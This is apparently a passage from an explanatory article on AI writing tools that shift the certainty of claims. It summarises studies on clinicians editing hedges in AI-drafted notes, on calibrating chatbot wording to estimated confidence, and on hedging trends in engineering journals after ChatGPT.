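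Belem and colleagues suggest comparing each rewrite with its source and rejecting those that change its certainty. If 40% of rewrites fail and failures are independent, the chance that at least one of three attempts preserves certainty is 1 − 0.4³, or about 94%. The real chance is probably lower, because a model that gets a sentence wrong once is likely to get it wrong again, and the judge comparing the two versions can also miss a change.

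### When experts check AI drafts

People who know the subject can correct a model's tone themselves. *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* covers 62,811 sections of AI-drafted notes from University of California Health clinics. When clinicians replaced passages in these notes, they added more hedges than they removed (10,381 against 6,990). They introduced hedges in 4,803 sections where the replaced text had none, and removed every hedge from the replaced text in 3,135.

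This is evidence that expert checking can offset a bias towards certainty, but the raw counts overstate its strength because the replacements were also longer, averaging 5.45 words per section compared with 3.8 for the text they replaced. Hedges rose by 49% and words by 43%, so the rate of hedging barely changed, from about 2.9 to 3.0 per 100 words. Clinicians may have been adding knowledge that the draft lacked, such as a possible diagnosis they hadn't said aloud during the appointment.

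The study's list of hedging terms also makes a shift towards uncertainty easier to find. It has 386 terms that make a text less certain and only 46 that make it more certain. It includes ordinary words such as "or" and "if", so almost any longer passage will contain more of them. But length can't explain why clinicians often changed "likely" to "possibly", so some of the shift is probably real.

More hedging doesn't always mean better calibration. In earlier interviews that the study cites, clinicians described phrases such as "low suspicion" as legal protection. Dermatologists' edits moved furthest towards uncertainty, while endocrinologists' and urologists' edits moved towards certainty on average.

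Checking can only catch changes in the text people read. *Trusted but Not Fully Verified* surveyed healthcare professionals and found that they verified 70% of AI-drafted content on average. Those who trusted the tools more checked less, and those who had seen errors checked more. If changes in certainty were spread evenly, catching every one in the checked text would still leave three in ten undetected. Experienced users may do better by concentrating on risky passages, but the survey can't show whether they do.

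*For the record* cites a more encouraging result, in which human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. Review would probably catch fewer lost hedges, though, because a missing "may" is much harder to notice than a misheard drug name.

### Rewriting to match a target confidence

A chatbot answering a question has no author's draft whose confidence it could preserve. In *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026) instead rewrite the chatbot's answer so that how confident it sounds matches how likely it is to be correct.

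They first estimate the model's confidence, for example by generating 20 answers to the same question and checking how many agree in meaning. They then correct that estimate with a formula fitted to questions whose answers they know:

corrected confidence = σ(w × logit(original confidence) + b)

Here logit(p) is ln(p / (1 − p)), σ is its inverse, which converts the result back to a probability, and w and b are fitted. With w = 1 and b = −1.4, a confidence of 0.90 would become 0.69.

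The next step is to find wording for the corrected figure. Yeh and colleagues built a list of hedging phrases and had three language models rate how sure each phrase sounds in various sentences. Because readers disagree about words like "probably", they recorded the spread of ratings as well as the average. The system retrieves the five phrases that best match the corrected figure and gives them to another model, which rewrites the answer. For example, "It is definitely Canberra" might become "It is probably Canberra".

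They tested the method on five open models' answers to three sets of questions. Calibration error is the average gap between how sure answers sound and how often they are right. When they fitted the formula to questions from the same set, it reduced this error by 38% to 58%. They also measured how surprised a reader who believed the wording would be to learn the truth. This surprise fell by 10% to 66%, depending on the questions and on how they estimated confidence.

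The same three models rated the phrases and judged the rewritten answers, so the results partly reflect how well the system matched those models' ratings. Yeh and colleagues checked the models against human ratings, but people might still interpret the rewritten answers differently.

A simpler version gave the rewriting model the target confidence but no phrases to use, and the wording matched the target less closely. Authors may likewise get better results by telling a model to keep the word "may" than by asking for a moderately confident tone.

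The method can't be applied directly to an author's draft. A model's confidence is a poor guide to the results of an unpublished trial, so the author would have to set the target. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) includes a prompt for editing answers to questions. It instructs a model to polish the wording of sentences tagged with confidence levels without changing those levels. An author could adapt the prompt by tagging her own claims.

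### Monitoring a whole collection

People who monitor a journal or newspaper rarely have the unedited drafts, so they have to compare new texts with older ones. They must keep the same sources, because a change in sources could look like a change in how people write. They also need several years of text from before 2022 to measure the earlier trend.

Cokyasar (2026), in *What Changed in Engineering Writing After Generative AI Chat Assistants*, followed 229 engineering journals that published at least 20 articles every year from 2015 to 2025. Cokyasar projected each measure's pre-ChatGPT trend forward and compared it with later abstracts. Hedges were 13% less common than projected, and emphatic words were 20% more common. Four formal words that models aren't known to favor, including "moreover", fell by 16%, so a general move towards formal prose is unlikely to explain these changes.

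Even with a fixed set of journals, the records can be misleading. About 8.5% of the articles listed only a year of publication, and the database dated these January 1. This created false peaks every January, so Cokyasar removed those articles from the monthly figures. Usable abstracts were also available for 99% of MDPI articles but only 36% of Elsevier articles, so the average could shift simply because Elsevier began to share more of them.

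Word counts are easy to run on every text, but they need a second measure because Cokyasar's emphatic words include "substantially" and "significantly", which often describe the size of an effect instead of the author's certainty. A judge could compare matched claims from old and new texts of the same kind, seeing each pair in both orders and without dates. Some pairs should come from two different years before 2022, to show how often the judge finds a difference without any AI editing. People should also rate a sample of the pairs.

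Such a comparison needs many pairs because claims from different papers vary in certainty. Suppose the newer claim sounds more certain in 42% of pairs and less certain in 37%, a net shift of 5 points. With 1,000 independent pairs, the 95% margin of error is about 5.5 points, so the shift could be due to chance. With 10,000 pairs, the margin is about 1.7 points.

Results should also be reported separately for each field. Hubarava and Ineichen analyzed their four collections of preprints separately so that the largest would not dominate. Artificial intelligence supplied 63% of the abstracts and medicine only 13%. In a pooled average, the downward turn in the hedging trend for artificial intelligence could have hidden the upward turn for medicine.

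Reporting by model generation is harder because authors seldom disclose which model they used, or that they used one at all. Cokyasar estimates that only 3.7% of engineering articles in 2025 disclosed AI help with writing, and four-fifths of those disclosures came from one publisher. Researchers could instead have each new model edit the same pre-2022 texts, using the same few prompts, and report increases and decreases in certainty separately. They would then know whether a model tends to make claims more or less certain before much of the text it edits is published. If published writing later shifted in the same direction, AI editing would become a more likely cause.
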